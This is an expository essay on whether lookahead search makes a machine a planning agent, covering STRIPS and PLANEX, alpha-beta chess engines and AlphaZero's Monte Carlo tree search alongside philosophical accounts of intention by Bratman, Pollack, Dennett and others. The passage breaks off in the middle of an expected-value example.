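# Search and intention: whether looking ahead makes a machine a planning agent

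## The question and its terms

A chess engine is a program that plays chess by calculating what would follow from the moves open to it. If its display shows "mate in five", the engine has found a way to force checkmate within five of its own moves, whatever the opponent replies. It then plays the first of those moves. Many people watching would say that it plans to mate, and few computer scientists would object, since they call this general kind of calculation "planning". Philosophers who study action use the same word for being settled on a course of action and holding to it, which seems to require more. We can therefore ask whether the engine plans to mate or only calculates how mate could come about. The same question arises for classical planners, which compute sequences of steps that lead to a goal, and for Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by sampling many possible continuations.

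### The vocabulary of search

A *state* is a way things could stand at a given moment. For the route planner on a phone, one state is the car being at a certain junction. An *action* turns one state into another, as when driving down a road takes the car to the next junction. The *goal* is the state the program has to reach, such as the car being at the station. The *model* is the program's stored information about where each action leads from each state and how much time or other resources it takes. A route planner's model is a road map with travel times.

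With these, the program can work out where a left turn followed by a right turn would lead, and how long it would take, before any car moves. This is *lookahead search*, which means computing the results of possible action sequences in a model before choosing an action. A *search program* is any system whose choices come from lookahead search.

In chess, the states are positions, the actions are legal moves, the goal is checkmate and the rules of the game are the model. Because the opponent chooses half the moves, a plan cannot be a single list of moves, and a proof of mate in five must include an answer to every possible reply. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract about reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from the results of its choices), describes another kind of model, which gives the probability that one state will follow another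 after a given action. Searching such a model yields an expected outcome for each option, whereas searching the route planner's map yields a definite one.

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) described AI work on planning in the 1980s as methods for searching the space of possible actions for a sequence that would achieve a goal. They added that, until shortly before then, planning systems had finished building the sequence before anyone began to carry it out, on the assumption that the world would not change in the meantime.

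### A recipe and having a plan

Suppose someone asks a route planner, out of curiosity, for the quickest drive from Lisbon to Tallinn. The directions it returns are a plan in the sense that they list steps that would bring a car to Tallinn. The user can print this plan, give it to a friend or compare it with a route that avoids tolls. But nobody *has* a plan to drive to Tallinn, because nobody intends to make the journey.

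In a footnote to *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) noted that "plan" can refer to an abstract structure, which he glossed as "some sort of partial function from circumstances to actions", or to a state that an agent is in. A partial function here is a rule that gives an action for some circumstances but not others. The engine's mate in five fits this description well because it gives a move for every position that the opponent can bring about along the way, and none for positions off that path. Bratman thought that a careful speaker might use "plan" for the structure and "having a plan" for the state, though he found this too awkward to keep up himself. His theory concerns the state. In his 1987 book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, intentions are elements of partial plans of action, and Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, quotes the book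 as saying that "plans are intentions writ large".

This report uses Bratman, Israel and Pollack's term *recipe* for the abstract structure. A recipe is a sequence of steps, or a rule for choosing steps, that would reach a goal, whether or not anyone intends to carry it out. An agent *has a plan* when it has settled on carrying out certain steps.

Martha Pollack had brought the distinction into computer science two years before that joint paper. Her *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors* contrasted a "data-structure view" of plans with a "mental phenomenon view" and placed the existing work on automatic planning under the first. She wanted the second because she was building a small program to answer questions about computer mail, and people who ask for help often have plans that would not work. In one example, a user wants to keep his mail file private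 from Tom and asks how to restrict the file's permissions to members of the faculty. If Tom is the system manager, the restriction will not keep him out. To point this out, as a helpful reply must, the program has to be able to ascribe to the user a plan that does not work as a recipe. In another example, Pollack plans to find out how her friend Kathy is feeling by calling the hospital and asking for her room. Pollack has this plan even if Kathy has already gone home and the call will not achieve its purpose.

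Pollack's definition has six clauses, three about belief and three about intention. An agent has a plan to do something by means of a set of acts if she believes that she can carry out each act, that carrying them all out will amount to doing the thing, and that each act plays a role. She must also intend each act, intend the whole set as a way of doing the thing, and intend each act to play its role. Pollack returned to the subject in "Plans as Complex Mental Attitudes", a chapter in *Intentions in communication* (1990). *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) summarises her definition by saying that the agent believes certain acts form "a recipe" for what she wants to do, believes she can perform them, intends each one, and intends to reach the result by performing them.

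The curious user of the route planner may well satisfy every clause about belief in Pollack's definition of having a plan. She owns a car, trusts the directions, and understands what each leg of the trip is for. She has no plan to drive to Tallinn only because she satisfies none of the clauses about intention. The definition therefore cannot settle by itself whether a chess engine has a plan. It explains having a plan partly in terms of intending, so one would first have to know what it would mean for an engine to intend something.

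Having a plan does not require a complete recipe. Grosz and Kraus describe Kate, whose new bicycle comes unassembled with instructions. She knows only where to find out how to build it, but they want their theory to allow that she can already have a plan to do so. A search program that has just found a forced mate in chess has a complete recipe, but it is unclear whether it has anything more than the recipe.

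Bratman, Israel and Pollack drew the distinction within the design of a single artificial agent, so it is not a distinction between people and machines. The agent's "plan library" holds recipes, which they compare to beliefs about which actions would be useful for which purposes. A separate store holds the plans the agent has adopted.

### Three uses of "intention"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three forms of intention, which a human chess player can illustrate. The first is intention for the future. On Friday she intends to play the Sicilian Defence on Sunday, though she may have done nothing about it yet. The second is intention in acting, the further aim of her action. On Sunday she moves a knight with the intention of attacking the queen. The third is intentional action. She moves the knight intentionally, which would not be true if she had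 accidentally knocked it across the board with her sleeve.

Philosophers disagree about which of these explains the others. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* set the terms of the modern debate, started from intentional action and thought that understanding it was enough to explain intention for the future. Donald Davidson at first tried to do without a separate state of intending, but changed his mind because a person can intend something before taking any step towards it, as when someone means to review a book she has not yet opened. Most later writers have followed him in treating intending as a state of mind. A minority, including Michael Thompson, hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, even if only slightly. If we applied that view to the engine after the first of the five moves, we would ask whether the game's progress towards mate is part of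 an intentional action, rather than what the engine has stored.

Bratman recommends starting with intentions about the future. A driver turning the key would not naturally say that she intends to start the car, because she is already starting it, and he takes this as a hint that intention is plainest before the action begins. He also argues for distinguishing doing something intentionally from intending to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to guide a missile into a target in each. She knows that the games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, but also that each target is hard to hit, so trying for both is a sensible way to raise her chances of hitting one. If she hits the first target through skill, just as she was trying to, it seems that she hit it intentionally. But if this means that she intended to hit it,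 then she equally intended to hit the other, since she was trying just as hard there. She would then have had two intentions that she knew could not both succeed, which would be irrational, yet she did nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that a person who does something intentionally must intend something, though not necessarily the thing she does intentionally.

If he is right, then a proof that a chess engine moves its rook intentionally would not yet show that it intends the mate four moves later. Planning to mate concerns moves that nobody has made yet, so intention for the future is the main concern here. The rook move alone doesn't show whether the engine has such an intention, because it would play the same move whether it was settled on the rest of the sequence or was going to work everything out again on its next turn. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks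 why people bother with intentions for the future when they could just decide what to do when the time comes. A program that searches from scratch before every move decides in that way.

### The argument

The case against calling a search program a planning agent can now be set out in four premises.

1. A search program produces recipes.
2. Having a plan takes more than producing a recipe.
3. The extra consists of commitment, ownership of the goal and concerns beyond the task.
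4. Search alone supplies none of these.

The conclusion is that lookahead search does not by itself give a machine plans or intentions.

*Commitment* to an intention means tending not to reconsider it and letting it guide and limit later reasoning. In Bratman's example, he has decided to fly home on Sunday. He does not keep asking himself whether to go, but he starts to think about how to get to the airport, and he rules out a ride that would clash with meeting a friend. *Ownership of a goal* is whatever makes a goal the system's own and not merely one that its designer or user gave it, as checkmate was given to the engine. *Concerns beyond the task* are other things that matter to an agent and could compete with the task, as when a player offers a draw in a winning position because she has a train to catch.

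Hardly anyone disputes that search programs produce recipes. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* explicitly opposes the claim that having a plan takes more than this. It proposes that planning is simply the simulation of outcomes from future decisions in a model of the environment. The evidence comes from experiments in which a first choice affects, with some probability, which options a second stage offers. First choices commonly reflect both the odds of reaching a given second stage and the rewards available there, as one would expect if the chooser were simulating ahead. The abstract also uses the proposal to argue against Bratman. On its reading, he holds that forming an intention ends deliberation and shifts thought from ends to means. If planning is simulation, deliberation is part of planning and cannot be over before planning starts. The chooser also settles ends and means together,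 even when choosing a drink and the path of the arm that reaches for it.

The proposal concerns planning as an activity, and one could accept it in full while denying that finishing the activity leaves anyone with a plan. For example, one could grant that the phone did all the simulating that the trip to Tallinn required and still deny that it had a plan. To overturn the premise, a critic would also need to claim that nothing is missing once a simulation has picked out the best option. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock (not to be confused with Martha Pollack) complains that theorists were quick to identify planning with a certain kind of search. But his reason is that human planners never know everything relevant to their problem, and that their plans fail more often from incomplete beliefs than from false ones. A search method that coped better with missing information might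 satisfy him without any appeal to commitment.

Each item on the list of extras can be disputed. Davidson wrote that an intention for the future is "like an interim report", a judgment of what is desirable given what one now knows, with no general reason to stand by it if that view of the situation turns out to be wrong. If that is all an intention is, the engine lacks much less than the argument implies, because its current best line closely resembles an interim report. Bratman thinks the comparison leaves out real pressures towards stability, since reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans that rest on the first. If intentions reduce to desires and beliefs, as some philosophers hold, a defender of the engine could say that its goal functions as a desire and its model as a belief. Pollack's six clauses include no condition on where a goal came from or whether the agent cares about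 anything else, so anyone who wants to require ownership or wider concerns has to argue for them separately.

The word "alone" matters in the last premise. The 1988 design places commitment outside the search for means, in a filter that screens out options incompatible with plans already adopted. If such a filter is enough for commitment, the premise can stand, but a modest addition to its search might then give a machine commitment, one of the things it lacked. A program whose model included the time its own deliberation takes would pose a harder challenge to the premise. It might calculate that reopening a settled question was not worth the time, and the search itself would then have produced something that behaves like commitment.

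## What planners, chess engines and Monte Carlo tree search compute

Whether a search program has anything like commitment depends partly on how much of its last calculation it keeps for its next action. A robot planner from around 1970 kept its whole plan while the robot drove from room to room, whereas a chess engine keeps a large table of scores and searches again before every move.

### Planning a delivery

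STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, set the pattern for decades of work on classical planning. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described the program in *STRIPS* before they had finished writing it. They meant it for the institute's robot research, which centred on Shakey, a wheeled machine that could push boxes and take television pictures. The Shakey project ran from 1966 to 1972, according to the institute's report *Shakey the Robot*.

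In STRIPS, a state is a list of statements in formal logic, such as that the robot is in room 1 or that a door connects rooms 1 and 2. An action has *preconditions*, the statements that must be true before it can happen, and two lists of effects. The *delete list* contains the statements the action makes false, and the *add list* contains those it makes true.

Suppose a van and a parcel are at a depot, and the goal is for the parcel to be at an office. Three actions are available.

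| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | van at depot, parcel at depot | parcel at depot | parcel in van |
| Drive | van at depot | van at depot | van at office |
| Unload | van at office, parcel in van | parcel in van | parcel at office |

STRIPS first tries to prove from the initial list of statements that the parcel is at the office. The proof fails, so the program looks for an action whose add list contains the missing statement. It finds unloading, which requires the parcel to be in the van and the van to be at the office. These preconditions become a subgoal, but the program cannot prove either of them yet. Loading would put the parcel in the van, and its preconditions already hold, so the program applies it, deleting "parcel at depot" from the list and adding "parcel in van". The van still has to be at the office. Driving would put it there, and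 its precondition also holds, so the program applies driving and then unloading. It can now prove that the parcel is at the office, and it outputs the recipe "load, drive, unload".

The loading and driving so far have only been edits to a list of statements, and nothing has moved. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished an *operator*, the description that the planner applies to such a list, from the *routine* that makes the robot do something.

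The two lists of effects also save work, because STRIPS assumes that a statement stays true unless the action deletes it. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, the logic did not settle whether the boxes in a room stayed where they were when a robot crossed it, so the program might have to prove this for each box that mattered. This is an instance of the *frame problem*, the difficulty of representing everything that an action leaves unchanged.

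STRIPS needs a search because it usually has to choose between several relevant actions. Driving would also have supplied something that unloading requires, so the van could have left at once. On that branch it arrives at the office empty. If there were an action for driving back, the search could still reach the goal from there, but with the wasteful plan "drive, drive back, load, drive, unload". Once one branch reaches the goal, STRIPS no longer needs the others. It keeps the sequence of actions from the successful branch, the statements that each action adds, and the statements it used to prove each action's preconditions.

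### Carrying out a stored plan

A separate program, PLANEX, carried out the plans that STRIPS produced. Fikes (1971) explained in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* that a real robot's actions may not have their intended effects and that its sensors may be inaccurate. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) pointed out in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* that making a new plan after every step would remove many of these difficulties, but they thought this would obviously take too much computation. PLANEX instead checked before each action whether some remaining part of the stored plan would still work.

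For this it used what Fikes called *kernels*. The kernel at any point in a plan is the set of statements that must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed, assuming that each action has its listed effects. PLANEX computed the kernels backwards from the goal. To get from the kernel after an action to the kernel before it, the program removed the statements the action would add and put in the ones it required. The delivery plan has four kernels.

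| Point in the plan | What must be true for the rest to work |
|---|---|
| Before loading | van at depot, parcel at depot |
| Before driving | van at depot, parcel in van |
| Before unloading | van at office, parcel in van |
| At the end | parcel at office |

The kernel before driving includes the parcel, even though the van can drive without it, because unloading requires the parcel and driving does not supply it.

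PLANEX tests the kernels backward from the goal and stops at the first one that holds. If the parcel slips off the ramp during loading and lands back on the depot floor, the only kernel that holds is the one before loading, so PLANEX repeats the loading. If a colleague has carried the parcel to the office, the last kernel holds and the task is over. If someone has taken it to a workshop across town, none of the kernels holds, and PLANEX calls STRIPS to search again. PLANEX compares the kernels with the system's record of the world, so a change has no effect until the robot's sensors detect it.

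Fikes traced a longer run that he expected the system to produce. The robot has to bring three boxes together, but its record of its surroundings contains three mistakes. It gives the wrong position for box 1, which is already next to box 2, leaves out another box, and lists a closed door as open. STRIPS plans six actions: go to box 1, push it to box 2, go into the next room, go to box 3, push box 3 back into the first room, and push it up to box 2.

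On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into the unrecorded box, backs away, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to the record. The same kernel still holds, so PLANEX issues the same action again. This time the robot gets to where box 1 should be and finds nothing there. A second picture corrects the record, which now shows boxes 1 and 2 side by side. PLANEX therefore skips the first push and sends the robot to the next room, but the door is closed and no kernel holds any longer.

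Even then, PLANEX keeps the old plan. It gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, so the new search can aim for any point from which the original plan would work again. In this case STRIPS finds a detour through a third room that brings both the robot and box 3 into the first room, where the last action of the original plan requires them to be. After the detour, PLANEX returns to the original plan and carries out its final push. Fikes and his colleagues reported in 1972 that a short sequence was typically enough to return to the old plan.

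Testing from the goal backwards sometimes also repairs bad plans. In the wasteful plan, the van drives to the office, returns and only then loads the parcel. PLANEX would find at the outset that the kernel before loading already holds, because the van and the parcel are both at the depot, so it would start there and skip the round trip. STRIPS occasionally produced plans in which one action exactly undid another, and Fikes and colleagues described skipping such actions as a by-product of the method.

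The 1972 system could also save a plan after finishing a task, replacing particular things with placeholders wherever the plan would still work. One plan sent the robot from room 1 through a door into room 2, where it pushed box 1 back into room 1. In the stored version, the robot goes from any room into an adjacent one and pushes an object from there into a third room, which may be the room where it started. STRIPS could then use the sequence as a single action in a later plan. PLANEX also worked from this general version, so if the robot found the door between the second and third rooms locked, PLANEX might be able to fill in the placeholders differently and send it through a fourth room. These stored sequences, which had a separate status from the plan being executed, resemble the recipes that Bratman, Israel and Pollack later placed in their agent's plan library.

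In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) acknowledged that research until then had mostly concerned "simple" plans, meaning linear sequences of actions by which one robot achieves one goal in a static environment. The environment in chess is not static, because the opponent also moves.

### Alpha-beta search

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so five moves by each side can be played in nearly three million billion ways. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 256 specially designed processors and could consider almost a quarter of a billion moves a second (van Gelder, 1997, *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*). At that rate, it would have needed about four months to go through all those sequences.

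Chess programs therefore stop looking ahead at some point and estimate how good the resulting positions are. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, credits Alan Turing with proposing this combination of a search function and an evaluation function in 1952. The *evaluation function* gives each position a number, with higher numbers for positions that are better for one side. A common unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn.

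*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish 8, the open-source engine that the paper's program, AlphaZero, played against, evaluated a position. Stockfish 8 represented the position by human-designed features, such as the pieces on each side, king safety and pawn structure. Its evaluation function multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. The sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, when one side may be a queen ahead only because the other has not yet recaptured. Stockfish 8 therefore ran a small extra search, called a *quiescence search*, to play out pending captures and checks before it applied the evaluation function.

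Suppose the program can play move A or move B, and it chooses moves to maximize the score while its opponent chooses moves to minimize it. Move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth 3 and 5. The opponent would choose the reply worth 3, so A is worth 3. The program then examines B, where the first reply leads to a position worth 2. Whatever the other replies are worth, B is worth at most 2, which is less than A, so the program stops examining B and plays A.

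Scoring each move by the opponent's best answer is called *minimax*, and skipping the remaining replies to B is *alpha-beta pruning*. The name refers to two bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score that the program can already guarantee for itself, which is 3 in the example after it has examined A. Beta is the score that the opponent can already hold it to. Pruning never changes the move that a full minimax search of the same depth would give, but how much it skips depends on the order of the replies. If the reply to B worth 2 had come after one worth 9, the program would have had to examine both. Engines therefore try to consider the strongest moves first. One way is *iterative deepening*, in which the program runs a shallow search, uses the results to order the moves for a slightly deeper one, and repeats this until its time runs out.

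Stockfish 8 also made cuts that can go wrong. For example, it cut off lines in which its position would be good even after a pass, on the assumption that passing would be worse than making the best available move. This assumption fails in *zugzwang*, where a player would be better off not moving, so the engine used simple rules to identify likely zugzwangs and didn't make the cut there.

In the small example, the search predicts that the program will play A and the opponent will give the reply worth 3. This line of best play for both sides is the *principal variation*, and the score of the current position is the score of the position at the end of it. An engine that displays "mate in five" has found a principal variation of nine moves, five of its own and four of its opponent's. The principal variation can change during a search, because searching deeper may uncover a better reply. It also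 changes from turn to turn, because the engine starts a new search from the new position after the opponent moves, even if the opponent played the predicted move. The engine has no step that corresponds to PLANEX's test of whether the rest of the stored sequence would still work.

A chess engine keeps many results from earlier searches in a *transposition table*, so that it can avoid evaluating a position twice. Different move orders often lead to the same position. If White plays the queen's pawn and then the c-pawn, and Black a knight and then the e-pawn, they reach the same position as if each had made those moves in the opposite order. The table stores the position's score, the depth of the search behind that score, and the best move found. When the engine reaches the position again, it can reuse the score if the earlier search was deep enough. Otherwise it can at least try the stored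 move first.

Engines normally keep this table from one move to the next. After the program and its opponent have each moved, the new position was part of the previous search, and many positions below it are still in the table, so the program can search them again quickly. The program replaces old entries when it needs space for new ones. A stored best move affects which moves the program searches first, but the program will play a different move if the new search gives it a higher score.

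Chess engines can keep some stored knowledge from one game to the next. Stockfish 8 could consult an *opening book*, a prepared collection of first moves, and an *endgame tablebase* that gives the best move in every position with up to six pieces, and in some with seven. People had built the tablebase in advance by working backwards from finished games. The tablebase counts as a recipe, though nobody made it for a particular game. Many engines can also *ponder*, or search during the opponent's turn, usually assuming that the opponent will play the predicted reply. Silver and colleagues turned pondering off for both programs in their match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8.

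### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax worked much less well in Go than in chess. The breakthrough in Go came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play and uses the results to decide which lines to sample next. Plaat recalls that the method looked strange to researchers who, like him, had been trained on minimax. They had learned that a program must try every move, because a harmless-looking move can begin a deep attack, but Monte Carlo tree search deliberately left moves out.

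Early versions of Monte Carlo tree search judged a position by quickly playing it out to the end of the game, often many times. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017 (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), used a neural network instead. For each position, the network returns an estimate of who will win and a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising the move looks before any search. AlphaZero, which followed in December, used nearly the same algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

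The program builds a tree of positions. For each move from each position in the tree, it stores the number of times the search has followed that move (N), the average of the evaluations found after it (Q) and the probability the network assigned to it (P). Each round of the search, called a simulation, has four steps.

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest selection score, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches one at the edge of the tree.
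2. *Expansion.* It adds the legal moves from that position to the tree, each with N set to 0.
3. *Evaluation.* The network estimates the result of the game from that position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and supplies P for each of the new moves.
4. *Backup.* The program goes back along the path to the starting position. For every move on the path it adds 1 to N and includes the new evaluation in Q, counted from the point of view of the player who makes that move.

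The selection score of a move is

Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as N grows. A larger c makes the program explore more widely.

Suppose a position has two moves, a knight move and a pawn move, and c is 1.5. The network gave the knight move a probability of 0.6 and the pawn move 0.4. The search has followed the knight move 10 times with an average result of 0.50, and the pawn move 5 times with an average of 0.55. The square root of the 15 total visits is about 3.87. The knight move scores 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 3.87 / 11, or about 0.82. The pawn move scores 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.4 × 3.87 / 6, or about 0.94, so the next simulation follows the pawn move.

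Suppose this simulation ends in a poor position, which the network evaluates at 0.10. The pawn move now has 6 visits and an average of 0.475. The total has risen to 16, so the knight move scores 0.827 and the pawn move 0.818, and the next simulation goes to the knight move. One bad result has redirected the search, but the scores are close, and a few more visits to the knight move would bring the pawn move back into consideration.

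AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in its training games, taking about 0.4 seconds per move, and AlphaZero ran 800. In match play, AlphaZero chose the move with the most visits. If it had stopped after the first 15 visits in the example, it would have played the knight move, which had 10 visits, even though the pawn move had a better average over its 5. An average over 5 visits is less reliable than one over 10, and a move collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well.

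Q is an average, whereas an alpha-beta engine uses the single best reply. With replies worth 3 and 5, move A from the earlier example would average 4 if the search had visited both equally often. But on the opponent's turns the search favours the replies that are best for the opponent, so it visits the reply worth 3 more and more often, and the average falls towards 3, the minimax value. Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging suits neural networks, which sometimes misjudge a position badly. Errors in different parts of the tree tend to cancel out in an average, while minimax passes the largest error up to the current position.

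After AlphaGo Zero plays a move and its opponent replies, the resulting position is usually already in the search tree. The program makes that position the new starting point, keeps the part of the tree below it and its stored statistics, and discards the rest. If 1,000 of 1,600 simulations followed the move the program played, and 400 of those continued with the opponent's actual reply, the next search starts with the results of about 400 simulations. If few simulations tried that reply, little carries over. The retained statistics still affect which moves the simulations follow, so the new search first explores moves that did well in the old one, but enough bad evaluations can shift it to other moves.

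The network itself stays the same throughout a match. Its weights are the product of earlier searches, because during training the program adjusted them after games against itself to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z the actual result, so the first part pushes the estimate towards what happened. The probabilities p are the network's own, and π is the share of visits that each move received in the search. The second part therefore trains the network to predict which moves a search would favour. AlphaZero's chess network went through 44 million training games in nine hours. During play the network also receives the last eight positions of the game, which tell it how the position on the board came about.

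### Speed and neural networks

In the 2017 match, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish 8 about 70 million. Van Gelder's figure for Deep Blue, from twenty years earlier, was higher than both, but he counted moves where Silver and colleagues counted positions. The three machines also ran on very different hardware. AlphaZero used four of Google's specialised chips, and Stockfish 8 used 64 processor threads with one gigabyte for its transposition table. Each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew 72. Silver and colleagues attributed the result to AlphaZero's more selective search, which its network directed to the most promising lines.

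Speed is therefore a poor guide to how well a program plays. Van Gelder thought this was true of Deep Blue as well. He objected to the popular view that it won by brute force, and stressed the chess knowledge that its builders, with a grandmaster's help, had put into the rules guiding its search.

Engines have since combined the two designs. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a small neural network as its evaluation function while keeping alpha-beta search. A chess move changes only a few of this network's inputs, so the engine can update the previous calculation instead of repeating it. This makes the network fast enough for a search that visits millions of positions a second. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, began in 2018 as an attempt to reproduce AlphaZero's approach. It kept Monte Carlo tree search and a much larger network that both suggests moves and evaluates positions. Such a network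 can also choose a move without search, but Leela normally uses it to guide the search.

The systems thus retain different information from one action to the next, but that alone does not settle whether any of it amounts to a commitment.

| System | Kept for the next action | Discarded | Before the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS with PLANEX | the plan and its kernels, the record of the world, and generalised plans from earlier tasks | branches of the search that did not become the plan | PLANEX tests the kernels from the goal backwards, and STRIPS searches again only if none holds |
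| Alpha-beta engine, such as Stockfish | transposition table, evaluation function, and any opening book or tablebase | the search tree, and table entries when space runs out | the engine searches from the new position, using the table to save time |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero | the part of the tree below the current position, with its visit counts and averages, and the network's weights | the rest of the tree | the program adds new simulations to the part it kept |

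## The case that forward search is enough for acting for reasons

A chess engine that searches again before every move may lack commitment and still act for reasons. A player who moves her knight because this will win the queen acts for a reason, even if she has not thought about what to do afterwards. Likewise, an engine may move its knight because its search found that the move wins the queen. On the classical philosophical view, to act intentionally is to act for reasons, so if "because" means the same in both cases, the engine's move is intentional too.

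### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. One method, the *physical stance*, is to trace the electrical events inside it, which would work in principle but take far too long. Another, the *design stance*, is to follow the steps of its program, assuming nothing breaks down. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict their moves this way. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the goals of chess, the rules and the information the computer had, and to expect that move. Dennett called this method the *intentional stance*, and he called anything whose behaviour it can explain and predict an *intentional system*.

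Dennett thought it a small step from saying that a chess computer has information and goals to saying that it has beliefs and desires, because people who play against the computer already assume it does more than store information. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English possesses its information in a sense, though he can't act on it. The chess computer uses its information to choose moves, so it must possess that information more in the way a believer does.

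Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. Someone who preferred to speak of "belief-analogues" would make the same predictions. He also called the computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", because the machine only plays chess.

Some philosophers think that a system has goals, in a minimal sense, if we can successfully predict its behaviour by attributing goals to it. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung holds that a chess program has the goal of capturing the queen if attributing that goal to it helps us predict or understand its moves. He takes such goals to be objective patterns in behaviour that exist whether or not anyone notices them. A pocket calculator has no goals by this test, because there is no state it keeps seeking out.

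However, none of this shows that search matters. A program that only looked up moves in an endgame tablebase would be at least as easy to predict from the intentional stance as Deep Blue. According to the definition summarised in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object is an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally, and the lookup program meets that condition. To show that forward search gives a machine reasons, we have to consider how it arrives at its moves.

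### The queen that came out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. But the program never represented anything like "I should get my queen out early".

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes this story and considers how such a tendency could arise. The program might try its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move is aggressive enough. If its designers set the standard for aggression with the middle game in mind, few opening moves would meet it, and the queen would come out too soon. Or the program's tactics for controlling the centre might be so weak that good opponents could force it to protect its knights with the queen. In that case, Cummins remarks, bringing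 out the queen is really the opponent's goal.

In Cummins's view, even a program with an explicit instruction to deploy the queen early would not believe that it should. It would execute the rule without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled. A representation counts as a belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. Cummins grants that a chess program represents the positions of the pieces, and that these representations play something like the role of beliefs.

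His distinction helps the defender of search. The early queen is a poor example of a machine's reason, because no representation of bringing the queen out early affects which move the program chooses. But when a search finds that a knight move wins the queen, the program has represented the positions after that move and after the replies it considered, and it moves the knight because of how those positions score. Assessment against evidence is harder for a chess engine, because a deeper search changes a score through more calculation, not through new information about the world. Shakey's system comes closer, because it could use the robot's pictures to correct its record of the world.

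### McDermott's defence of Deep Blue

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, many commentators objected that the machine understood nothing and had only searched "blindly" through millions of sequences of moves. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) argued that this objection rested on a mistake. A year earlier, he had told his AI students that computers would not challenge the best human players for many years.

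He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must refer to parts that are not themselves intelligent. Neither a single neuron nor a single step of Deep Blue's search is intelligent. Grandmasters cannot tell by introspection how they find their moves. Suppose that most of a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the current position with 10,000 positions she has studied. People call this insight because the right position just occurs to her. If a computer did the same thing, they would call it blind because they could see it laboriously checking all 10,000.

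McDermott also pointed out that chess masters can understand a log of Deep Blue's computations. IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match, and McDermott said that handing them over would have been like bugging the hotel room where a player discusses strategy with his assistants. This is the best evidence in his essay that a search supplies something like reasons, because chess masters can follow in the log how the machine compared moves by their consequences.

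McDermott's comparison with flight is less convincing. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it does not flap its wings. But flying depends on what something does in the air, while acting for a reason depends partly on how the action came about. A player who puts down the wrong piece by mistake and happens to win the queen did not make the move because it won the queen. McDermott also called Deep Blue only a "little bit" intelligent overall, because it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

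Ten years after the match, Dennett made the bolder claim in MIT Technology Review (2007) that, as far as anyone knew, Kasparov's brain was also a massively parallel search engine, with excellent methods for avoiding unpromising lines. If so, search is enough for a player who certainly acts for reasons. But his reason was that nobody had described any other way to do the work, and he admitted that nobody knew how Kasparov's brain did it. McDermott was inclined to think that grandmasters do not search as Deep Blue does. Kasparov's brain is therefore not yet evidence that search is enough.

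### Butlin's argument

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes a case for search that does not rely on any likeness to the brain. He assumes that agency comes in a range of forms. He argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for the minimal form, and that those that also search forward in a model of their environment are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". His argument, as Dung reports it, can be set out in premises.

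1. The system represents which states will follow from its actions, and with what probability.
2. It also represents how valuable those states are.
3. Facts of these kinds count in favour of some actions, given the system's goals.
4. The system uses its representations of these facts to choose what to do.

Butlin concludes that the system acts for reasons. This follows only if acting on such facts is enough for acting for a reason, and Dung denies that it is.

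Suppose a program that routes a delivery van has to choose between a motorway and a back road. On the motorway, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.7 and an hour late with probability 0.3. On the back road, it always arrives ten minutes late. The program gives arriving on time a value of 10, arriving ten minutes late a value of 8 and arriving an hour late a value of 0. It calculates the expected value of each action as

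Σ P(result | action) · V(result)

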